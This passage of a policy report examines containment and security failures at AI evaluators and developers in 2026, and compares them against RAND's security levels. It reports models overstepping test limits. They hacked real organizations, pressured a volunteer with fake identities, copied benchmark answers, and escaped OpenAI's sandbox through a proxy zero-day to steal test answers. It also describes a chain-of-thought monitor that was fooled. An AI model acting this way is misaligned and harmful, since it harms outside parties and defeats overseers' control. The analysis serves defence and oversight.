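Even known incidents can take a long time to become public. METR disclosed the March theft about five months later. Irregular, whose test environments let several developers' models reach real systems, is a clearer example. On August 7, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company declined to say whether the problem had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It had also affected Google. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue,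 seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular had told all four companies in late July, and Google was the last to disclose it. For several weeks, a count of public cases would have missed one that both Irregular and Google knew about.

The accounts are also largely unverified. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* and ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* both attribute the main facts to METR, so they don't independently confirm them. Calif's review is better evidence, but METR hired Calif, and only METR's summary of the firm's findings is public.

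According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI developers to let independent researchers lead or closely review investigations when AI agents cause serious incidents. METR had earlier documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, in a review for which four companies supplied confidential information. Those cases differ from break-ins at evaluators, but their number suggests that a systematic search can find many incidents. Nobody appears to have made a similar search for break-ins at evaluators.

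METR also showed its account to several partner AI companies before publication and made what it calls minor wording changes in response. This was probably sensible, since the post dealt with one company's credits and other companies' confidential data. But METR doesn't say what it changed, so readers can't check whether the changes were minor.

Other agreements give a developer far more control. In the summer of 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact. The two evaluators could not independently reveal what OpenAI had removed. If similar terms applied to an evaluator's own security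 failures, a published account could leave out important facts without any sign that they were missing.

Readers still have good reasons to believe most of what METR has published. METR admitted that its staff restored a vulnerable tool during an attack and failed to notice $600,000 of unauthorized use. An organization that wanted only to protect its reputation would have had little reason to disclose either fact. METR also separated what it knew from what it suspected, for example about how the March attacker found the server.

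Evaluators that publish incidents may nevertheless lose work, because a developer could prefer an evaluator with no published incidents, even one that never looked for any. Developers could reduce this problem by requiring every evaluator to report intrusions to them privately within a fixed time, and by letting a neutral body publish the totals without names. Evaluators could then learn which attacks were common, and an honest report would do less damage to the evaluator that made it.

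## Test environments that let models reach real systems

In 2026, models under test at Irregular and at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted real people and organizations. Before then, developers' published terms for evaluators had included almost nothing about containment. By the end of August, Anthropic was asking its outside cyber evaluators to commit to a written list of containment measures.

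### How containment differs from secrecy

Logins, encryption and codenames keep outsiders away from what an evaluator holds, while containment stops a program the evaluator has started from reaching outsiders. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, draws this distinction between ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target, and "control incidents", in which an AI system is the source. One event can be both, for example when a model breaks into another company's server.

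Cyber evaluations are especially likely to cause control incidents because the evaluator asks the model to break into things, often with its safeguards off. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must get into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information. Everything in the exercise is fictional, so an evaluator worried only about theft might not protect it heavily. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) argues that such an environment now needs the same security as any other system the company's models run in, because a capable agent is a threat even with no sensitive information nearby.

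Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* points out that most security products protect an organization from attackers, while few tools protect everyone else from a skilled attacker that the organization itself is running.

### The open connection at Irregular

Irregular typically runs thousands of simulated attacks before a developer releases a model, and often has only two or three days to do it. One scenario tests whether a model could help a dishonest employee get into a company's database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and checked that no real business used it, but missed a little-known website with the same name.

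The shared name would have done no harm in a sealed environment. Anthropic and OpenAI had both told their models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Most runs stayed inside the practice network. In a few, a model found the real website, mistook it for the target and broke in. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

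Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching 141,006 stored test runs. It found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Four of the runs involved the company with the shared name, where Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The other two were unrelated to the shared name. In one, Claude published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic initially reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

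In a later post, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which also occurred in an environment built by the same partner. Anthropic's first search had missed a group of transcripts, which it found in August only because it was collecting material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar criticized the company for taking about three months to detect an incident from April. The January incident went unnoticed for even longer. Anthropic could search for these incidents because it had kept the transcripts. Under zero data retention, the evaluator may be the only party able to do such a search.

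### Who was responsible

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during a test at Irregular. All three blamed some form of misconfiguration in the testing environment, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Google's case, which Constantin reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, became public later.

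Anthropic said the open connection resulted from a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and that either company could have prevented the incidents by checking the connection beforehand or watching the logs. It said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. Irregular attributes the shared name to human oversight and most of the other problems to its controls on internet access. It now wants a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with its customers, which suggests that the parties had no adequate written record of whether the environment should be online.

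Irregular's account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. Irregular says the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey quoted in The Record, objected that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He also noted that Irregular gave no dates for its corrective measures and no criteria for outsiders to check them. His criticism seems fair, since a developer deciding whether to trust the repaired environment would want those details.

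To address the shared name, Irregular proposes checking fictional names again before each run, because people register new domains all the time. It would be simpler to use addresses that nobody can register, such as those ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing. Models might recognize such an address as fake, which would make the test less realistic. Closing the connection would have prevented all of the incidents, including those that didn't involve a shared name, which neither remedy would have prevented.

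### Deliberate internet access at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately left the test environment connected to the internet so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

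In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the agent from succeeding.

Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both rates are far higher than Irregular's 1 in 10,000. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tests used different models and tasks, but open internet access and unclear limits probably account for some of the difference.

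On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on July 25. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, and AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself.

AISI lists several causes, including some of its own decisions. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to limit their activity on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

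The agents also affected one another. One left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it left behind. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another developer's agent had left exposed. An evaluator that tests competing models at the same time could therefore have misleading results as well as a security problem. Giving each run a fresh machine would not have prevented this, because the agents left the material on the public internet.

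AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, and it is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. It is also checking past evaluations for similar behaviour.

In a smaller case, Frontier Security, a US testing firm, had blocked most of the internet but left the code-hosting site GitHub reachable so that its system could maintain software packages. According to ComplexDiscovery, the model it was testing, Kimi, used that access to copy the benchmark's files and read the answers. No outsider was harmed, but the test was worthless as a measure of Kimi's ability.

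### Why evaluators can't rely on the model to stop

Evaluators would need less containment if models reliably stopped once they reached a real system. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than model failures, partly because its newest model had stopped when it recognized that its target was real. Anthropic has since revised this view. When its researchers reran that model from earlier points in the same test, it usually continued the attack.

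Anthropic now says that its models tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to real systems, but even a much lower rate would matter to an evaluator that runs a test thousands of times.

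In the same study, Anthropic tested a type of monitor that examines a model's chain of thought after a run. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions during a run, caught the behaviour reliably. Evaluators therefore need to monitor a model's network activity as well as its chain of thought.

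Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

### What Anthropic requires of its partners

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23. By August 31 it had resumed those run by outside partners, under new conditions. Anthropic says it follows these conditions internally and has asked every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them. The conditions apply in full when a partner runs cyber evaluations with its own software or test environment.

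The conditions are far more specific than anything OpenAI has published about how evaluators should keep information secret. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model's API, and the API key must be kept outside the environment so that the model can't read it. The evaluator must check this setup before every evaluation. It must also confirm that the task is solvable, since models that can't finish a task the intended way often look for another way.

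Anthropic says to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas a false claim may lead a model to conclude that whatever it can reach must be part of the exercise.

The US agencies' document covers many of the same topics. Its ten voluntary practices are for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" agents. The table compares the two documents and also draws on The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, which summarizes the agencies' later practices.

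| Subject | Anthropic's conditions for cyber evaluators | US agencies' voluntary practices |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | None by default, except to the model's API | A strict list of permitted connections where possible, through a monitored gateway |
| Limits on the task | Targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt | Clear instructions on scope and restrictions |
| Tests of the barrier | Supervised attempts by the model itself to escape, without internet access | Attempts by people and AI systems to defeat the controls |
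| Monitoring | Continuous, covering the model's thinking, actions and network use | Monitoring for unexpected activity, with traps that reveal an agent outside its bounds |
| Response | An alert to a person and an end to the run | Rapid shutdown, preservation of evidence and checks before a restart |
| Reporting | No procedure in the published list | Notice to affected parties and government, and to the public where appropriate |

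The gap in Anthropic's list matters because the company's own incidents affected outsiders who didn't know about them. The agencies also recommend a channel for victims to report problems to the organization running the agent. Anthropic's private contracts may set a deadline for incident reports, but the company hasn't published one.

The agencies' definitions could also improve those contracts. Under OpenAI's rules for ordinary suppliers, a model's attack on an outside party might not count as a security incident. The agencies' definition of a control incident covers significant uninstructed actions that break a task's limits, including implicit ones. It also includes near misses as a separate category. A developer could copy these definitions into its agreements and attach a 24-hour deadline to them.

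The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the agencies also want organizations to do a structured risk assessment before each evaluation and to proceed only once their leaders are satisfied with the risk. At a small evaluator, the leader who signs off may also have designed the test, so an outside reviewer would be a better check.

### Promises still open in December

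OpenAI has published less. The review it promised on August 4 covers isolation, credentials, monitoring and incident reporting. It also covers how OpenAI identifies risky evaluations, handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and decides when a run must stop. In a post about its Astra model the same month, OpenAI said it would give testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk evaluations. The word "recommended" suggests that the controls are advice rather than a condition of access.

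As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the outcome of the review or the controls. It has published other guidance for outside assessors, with four areas and seven principles (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle would give developers time to fix a problem before assessors publish it. In November, OpenAI defended the limits of its new programme for assessors working inside the company by saying that no standards yet existed for such work (Boise State Public Radio, 2026, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

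Irregular promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely, and OpenAI said it would take part. Irregular gave no date, and the paper does not appear to have come out. The paper could be valuable because few organizations have run as many cyber evaluations as Irregular.

METR said on August 31 that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It promised a fuller update soon but does not appear to have published one. The initial result is only modest reassurance, because Anthropic's first search missed an incident. METR's findings about its own evaluations are especially relevant because Anthropic has hired it to investigate all four Claude incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR wide access to transcripts and employees. AISI also plans an independent review by METR.

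The agencies' practices are the closest thing to a shared standard, but nobody certifies that evaluators follow them, and developers don't have to ask whether they do.

### Realism and the cost to small evaluators

Irregular makes a reasonable case for giving models some internet access during tests. Attackers use the internet, so a model that fails an offline test might still succeed in a real attack. A developer that relied on the offline result could release the model with weak safeguards, which could harm many more people than a badly contained test could.

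But evaluators can often get that realism without an open connection. They can copy the necessary tools into the environment beforehand, or allow connections to only a few sites and monitor those connections closely. AISI used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, so it evidently found them workable. Anthropic also allows exceptions for outside evaluators if it can work out with them how to detect and stop a model that goes beyond what the test allows. Evaluators should have to show why a test needs the internet, because the people whose systems a model might attack have not agreed to take part.

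Some of the new conditions, such as checking that a task is solvable and that the environment is closed, would improve tests even if security were no concern. An impossible task can't measure a model's ability, and a model that finds the answers online gets a score that overstates its ability.

The burden on small evaluators is a stronger objection, particularly to real-time monitoring. Irregular explains that ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what happens in a cyber evaluation, because the model is supposed to attack something. Suppose a real incident occurs once in 10,000 runs and a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Staff would have to review about 100 false alarms to find the real incident, perhaps within a two-day test. A company with 50 employees would struggle to do this, and a nonprofit with ten might decline the work.

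Pausing evaluations can also do harm. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of its pre-release models for up to five and a half weeks. A commercial evaluator could lose income during a pause that long, and if a developer kept releasing models in the meantime, the public would lose an independent check on them.

However, Anthropic's conditions apply only to evaluators that test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, not to those that study public models with their safeguards on. Closing the connection and verifying that it is closed is the most effective measure and also one of the cheapest. Monitoring is expensive mainly if every evaluator has to build its own. Anthropic could lend its partners the monitors it has already developed that catch this behaviour. The taskforce of developers, evaluators and security specialists that Hurel and colleagues describe would be a natural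 place to share such tools.

A developer would learn more by asking an evaluator to demonstrate before a test that its environment is closed than by considering the evaluator's size. The incidents happened at a well-funded security company and at a government institute with its own security team, so they aren't a reason to favour large evaluators. Smaller organizations may have had fewer incidents only because they run fewer tests of this kind or haven't searched their records.

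## How this compares with the developers' own security

Developers and the EU code call for evaluators to have "sufficient" or "appropriate" security, but neither defines a level. Developers' own security has a common scale, published by RAND, a US public policy research organization. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers into five categories and describes the security that would probably stop each one. Lahav, who helped write the scale, co-founded and heads Irregular, an evaluator.

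### Five categories of attacker

The categories describe individual operations rather than organizations, because an intelligence agency may put far more effort into one target than another. "OC" stands for operational capacity.

| Category | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and skilled hackers who attack at random | One, with some expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
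| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure or, for insiders, existing access |
| OC4 | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as intercepting communications |
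| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Access built up over decades |

Each security level has the same number as the category of attacker it should stop. For example, a system at security level 3 (SL3) can probably stop an OC3 operation.

OC3 is an odd mixture of insiders and criminal groups. A disgruntled researcher doesn't have $1 million or nine colleagues, but already has a login and knows where the valuable files are. Nevo and his co-authors put the two together because defending against either costs about the same, although some of the defences differ.

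The thief who took METR's key in March 2026 probably belongs in the lowest category, which includes skilled hackers who attack at random. The hackers who targeted METR in May seem closer to OC2 or OC3, and METR believes they failed. The key stolen in March was on a researcher's own server, so the theft doesn't put METR's main platform below SL1, but it does show that an evaluator can lose a credential to the weakest kind of attacker.

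The budgets date from 2024 and may now be misleading. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources more dangerous. In May, METR's attackers already used AI agents to search for weaknesses, so one person with $10,000 can probably do more than the table suggests.

### What each level requires

For each level, RAND (2024) describes a benchmark, a set of controls that an organization would need at a minimum. Each benchmark includes all the controls from the levels below it.

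| Level | Examples of controls |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Multi-factor authentication, a log of who opens sensitive files, basic security training |
| SL2 | Weights stored only on servers, hardware keys for sensitive access, guarded data centres, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, approval by more than one person, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
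| SL4 | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, a ban on devices near the weights, occasional integrity tests for staff, four independent layers |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, protection equal to that for top-secret information, eight independent layers |

SL3 also includes the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171, which US defence contractors must meet at the second level of their certification scheme. An evaluator that passed a comparable assessment would therefore have met part of SL3.

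Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. They interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere about how feasible each method would be for each category of attacker. The answers helped determine the security level at which each control is first required. For example, a defence against a method that only states can use isn't needed until SL4.

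The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some wanting a few dozen at most. RAND describes the benchmarks as information for security teams, not as a standard, so two companies that both claim SL3 might have quite different protections.

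RAND revised the report in June 2024, but only to add acknowledgments, correct the formatting and expand an appendix. In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale to the know-how behind AI models, keeping the original attacker categories and levels. Separately, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn RAND's highest level into detailed requirements for AI data centres.

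### What developers say they are aiming for

The EU code of practice requires each developer that signs its safety chapter to name the attackers its security should stop. The list must include insiders and outside attackers who aren't working for a state, which corresponds roughly to OC3. The code doesn't set a target like this for evaluators.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a policy that a developer could adopt to follow the code. Under it, a developer would aim for SL3 before developing a model with certain dangerous abilities, such as succeeding half the time at hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. It would also encrypt unreleased weights, limit unmonitored access by its own staff and guard against insiders. The developer would not need to protect a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief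 would gain little from it.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. The 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It recommends SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has its own categories. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release, including security controls, and a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development too.

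Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a security standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is different from RAND's SL3. ASL-3 was meant to protect against criminals, corporate spies and most other attackers without a state's resources, but not against state operations that specifically target Anthropic. A May 2025 amendment also excluded insiders with advanced access to the systems that handle weights. RAND's SL3 covers disloyal insiders, including senior researchers, so Anthropic's standard was narrower on that point.

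The company has since reorganized the policy. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, is built around a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic says the roadmap is meant partly to push its own departments to work together on these goals, but outsiders can't tell from a goal on a roadmap what protects a model today. Some goals are also quite modest. In April, Anthropic reported meeting two of them by starting a set of ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

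### What they report and what outsiders have checked

A statement about measures already in place is better evidence of a developer's security than a target. When Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model, it reported in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that two people had to authorize access to model weights, that staff computers ran only approved software, and that it limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. According to METR's example policy, OpenAI and Google also added security measures in 2025 for models that might help someone make a biological weapon.

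These are the companies' own accounts. In 2024, RAND listed eight urgent measures that leading developers had not yet fully implemented. They included keeping all copies of the weights in a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and hiring outside teams to simulate serious attacks. Anthropic's measures address some of these, but no public list shows which of the eight each developer has since completed.

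In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers' current security level is "not publicly stated anywhere". She adds that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, though she expects this to become less common. A developer that did this would not meet even SL2, which requires the weights to stay on servers. But she doesn't name a company, and the practice may have ended since the talk.

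Outside checks cover only parts of the developers' security. OpenAI and Anthropic have SOC 2 Type 2 reports on services they sell to businesses. These reports are stronger evidence than METR's Type 1 report. But customers mainly want to know whether their data is safe, so a report written for them may reveal little about whether an employee could copy the model weights.

More direct evidence comes from the evaluator METR, which reported in March 2026 that a member of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. RAND recommends this kind of test, in which a skilled outsider has permission to look for weaknesses. But the test was limited in scope and provides little evidence about Anthropic's physical security or its protection of model weights. METR and Redwood Research's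 later review of monitoring at OpenAI was similarly narrow.

Anthropic has also made outside review of its risk reports more independent. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request these reviews and must approve the reviewers. A reviewer can judge a risk report's argument by reading it, but checking security controls, such as whether a former employee's account still works, is a separate task.

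Nobody appears to have published an independent finding that any developer has reached a particular RAND level. Another RAND study, of how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security rules, identified four things that make such rules effective: clear requirements, capable institutions, verification and enforcement. Developers have written requirements for themselves, but outsiders can verify only a small part of what they do.

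### Developers and evaluators side by side

The evaluators' column in this table relies heavily on METR because it has published the most. "Unknown" means there seems to be no reliable public information.

| Subject | Developers | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Assets held | Weights, training methods, unreleased models and customers' data | API keys, transcripts, findings and some of the developers' confidential information; usually no weights |
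| Security staff | Dedicated teams; sizes unknown | METR: a security lead, with a team planned. Apollo Research: three people in a combined infrastructure and security team in August 2026. Irregular: unknown |
| Identity and device controls | Anthropic: approval by two people for access to weights, and approved software only. OpenAI and Google DeepMind: details unknown | METR: phishing-resistant logins, approved devices and approved software. Apollo: strong authentication and laptop protection, details unknown |
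| Insider measures | Background checks and limits on access to weights, under the EU code; details unknown | METR: background checks, codenames and access by project. Others: mostly unknown |
| Monitoring | Anthropic and OpenAI: monitoring of internal AI agents. Wider monitoring: details unknown | METR: central logs and alerts, with monitoring of API keys added in 2026. Apollo: logging, details unknown |
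| Physical security | Details unknown | METR: reliance on Amazon for data centres; office security unknown. Apollo: some measures, details unknown |
| Outside assurance | OpenAI and Anthropic: SOC 2 Type 2 for business services, and outside tests of some internal monitoring | METR: SOC 2 Type 1 and simulated attacks by a consultant. Apollo: certification in progress in November 2025. Irregular: unknown |
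| Target attacker | Google DeepMind: RAND's levels, depending on the model. Anthropic in 2025: most attackers without a state's resources. OpenAI: unknown | None named |

The largest visible difference is in staff. METR's job advertisement *Chief Information Security Officer* describes security as "becoming its own dedicated team", which the new officer will lead. RAND's benchmark for SL2 already expects qualified security staff to be available at all times. An organization with one or two security specialists can't provide that without hiring an outside firm to cover nights and holidays.

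The difference in ordinary controls may be smaller. METR requires physical keys or trusted devices for logins, and RAND doesn't call for hardware keys until SL2. METR also restricts which programs can run on its computers, and Anthropic says it does the same. But METR's and Anthropic's controls may cover different systems.

The targets are harder to compare because no evaluator seems to have published which attackers it aims to stop. A developer that has done so can test itself against those attackers, for example by hiring ten professionals for several months to see whether they can get in. Without a stated target, even a very detailed list of an evaluator's controls doesn't show whether they are enough. Evaluators could fix this with little effort. METR, for instance, could say that it aims to stop OC2 operations against its data on public models and OC3 operations against its access to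 unreleased ones.

### Why the same controls would not be enough

RAND wrote its scale for protecting model weights. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, which makes some defences possible, such as limiting outgoing data. If a developer limits outgoing data to 10 megabits per second, a thief would need more than 18 days to copy a two-terabyte model, and someone might notice in that time. At the same rate, an API key would take a fraction of a second to steal, and a million words of transcripts about five seconds. The limit therefore helps protect weights, the developer's most valuable asset, but does almost nothing to protect the keys and transcripts that matter most to an evaluator.

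Evaluators could reasonably skip some of the other controls too. An organization that never holds a model's weights doesn't need special hardware to run the model without revealing them. Quick detection, however, is especially valuable to evaluators, because the developer can cancel a stolen key and end the thief's access to the model, whereas someone who has copied the weights can keep using them for years.

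Someone who stole an access key to a helpful-only model could do serious harm in an afternoon, and no one can undo the theft of a transcript. An evaluator therefore can't assume it is safe because it holds less than a developer.

RAND's 2026 extension, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, fits evaluators better because it covers algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. METR's most sensitive category of data includes this kind of information, such as how a developer trains its models. An insight may be only a few lines of code, and someone can reveal it in a short conversation or leave it visible on a screen. The experts RAND consulted worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference or social event.

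The main proposed defence is compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. METR does this with codenames and project-specific permissions. The third of the new levels would also require formal data classification, an insider threat programme, separated networks and supplier checks. METR has published versions of the data classification and network separation. That isn't enough to place it at the third level, partly because each new level also includes the corresponding controls for model weights, many of which make no sense for an evaluator.

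The experts in the extension also thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, careless employees and former staff, which is why small mistakes matter so much. The March theft at METR combined two of these weaknesses.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that an organization might choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights but only SL2 for its insights. Evaluators could do the same. An API key with a low spending limit for a public model needs little protection, while a key to a helpful-only model might need as much as some of the developer's own systems.

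RAND's benchmarks give developers a reason to check evaluators' security. SL2 includes a review of suppliers' security, and SL3 requires supply-chain security to match the organization's own. Nevo and colleagues list "vendors with access to information" among 38 ways to steal a model. A developer that aimed for SL3 but gave an evaluator sensitive access without checking its security would leave a gap in its own defences.

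Neither RAND scale is meant to measure containment, since both deal with people who want to take something from the organization.

### Developers have failed too

The most serious containment failure made public in 2026 happened in OpenAI's research environment, during a test that OpenAI ran itself, so it is not safe to assume that developers are more secure than outside evaluators.

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software weaknesses, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. The test environment had no direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the models could install software packages only through a proxy, an internal server that fetched and stored the packages.

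The models found a zero-day, a weakness unknown to the software's maker, in the proxy. They used it to escape the test environment, then gained wider permissions and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test. Using stolen credentials and more zero-days, they broke into its servers and took solutions from its main database.

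OpenAI believes the models were fixated on solving the test. The models also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other online services. They relayed traffic through one of these accounts and stored data in another.

This failure is in some ways more worrying than the ones at Irregular, where a simple check would have found the open connection. OpenAI had closed the direct connection and left one narrow route, a proxy, for a practical purpose, and its models used it to get out. Anthropic's later rules for outside evaluators would forbid such a proxy by default.

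The incident also shows why RAND wants several independent layers. At SL3, an organization should assume that an attacker has zero-days or inside access. OpenAI's models had both, in effect, since they started inside the company's network. Either there was no barrier between the proxy and the machine with internet access, or the models got past that barrier too. The incident doesn't show what level OpenAI's protection of its weights had reached, because the models were looking for test answers and OpenAI has not reported any theft of weights.

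Developers also make simpler mistakes. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes two at Anthropic in March 2026, neither of which required a sophisticated attacker. A misconfigured content system made information about Claude Mythos Preview, then unreleased, public before the company intended. Evaluators take great care not to reveal such details. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

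These failures don't prove that evaluators are safer. Developers have many more employees and systems, attract more attackers and probably face more pressure to disclose what goes wrong. They can also respond on a scale that evaluators can't match. OpenAI's security team detected unusual activity, and the company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. It then imposed strict controls on its infrastructure, even though they slowed its research.

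The developers' security failures give evaluators good reason to ask for evidence of a developer's security, particularly when the developer stores an evaluator's unpublished test questions. If a breach exposed those questions, models could learn the answers and the evaluator might have to write a new test.

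## Whether a small evaluator can withstand a state-level attacker

The outsiders known to have targeted evaluators seem mostly to have wanted money or free computing time. An intelligence agency would have more people and more patience. It would also want different things, some of which it could get more easily elsewhere.

### What a state would gain

The table ranks what a state might want, from most to least valuable. The order is a judgement, and a state with a particular need might rank the items differently.

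| What a state could take | Where it would find it | How long it stays useful | Other ways to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, or its data centres | Years | Few |
| A route into the developer | An evaluator's accounts or staff | Until somebody notices | Other suppliers, or the developer's own employees |
| Training methods | An evaluator's confidential files | Months or years | Recruitment of the developer's staff |
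| Knowledge of a model's weaknesses | Transcripts and draft reports | Until the developer fixes them | Experiments on the public model |
| Use of a reduced-safeguard model | An API key | Until the key expires | Open models, or jailbreaks |
| Release plans | Email and calendars | Days or weeks | Rumours and the press |

A state that copied a model's weights could train the model to stop refusing requests and run it without the developer seeing any prompts. Few evaluators hold weights, so a state that wants them usually has to attack the developer or its data centres.

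Attackers could still use an evaluator to reach a developer. If hackers took over a METR researcher's email account, a developer's engineers would probably open a document sent from it. Evaluators who work inside a developer, as six of Apollo Research's did at OpenAI, may also have accounts on its systems. According to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP*, the security company CrowdStrike thinks Chinese hackers attack technology firms partly to reach those firms' customers.

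A reduced-safeguard model is probably worth less to a state than to a criminal, because a state has alternatives. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are seven months behind closed ones at directing cyberattacks. A stolen key might therefore put a state's hackers several months ahead in that skill, but only while the key worked.

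They would also have to send their plans through an American company's servers. The Insider's *Китайские хакеры, связанные с властями КНР, выдавали себя за бывшую сотрудницу* cites an analyst who says Chinese hackers increasingly run Chinese models on their own machines, where US developers can't monitor them.

A state might prefer to use the key for distillation, which takes a very large number of answers. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused foreign organizations, mainly in China, of copying American models this way on an industrial scale. An evaluator's key is useful for this if it has a high usage limit and nobody monitors its use closely.

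### Evidence that states target small organizations

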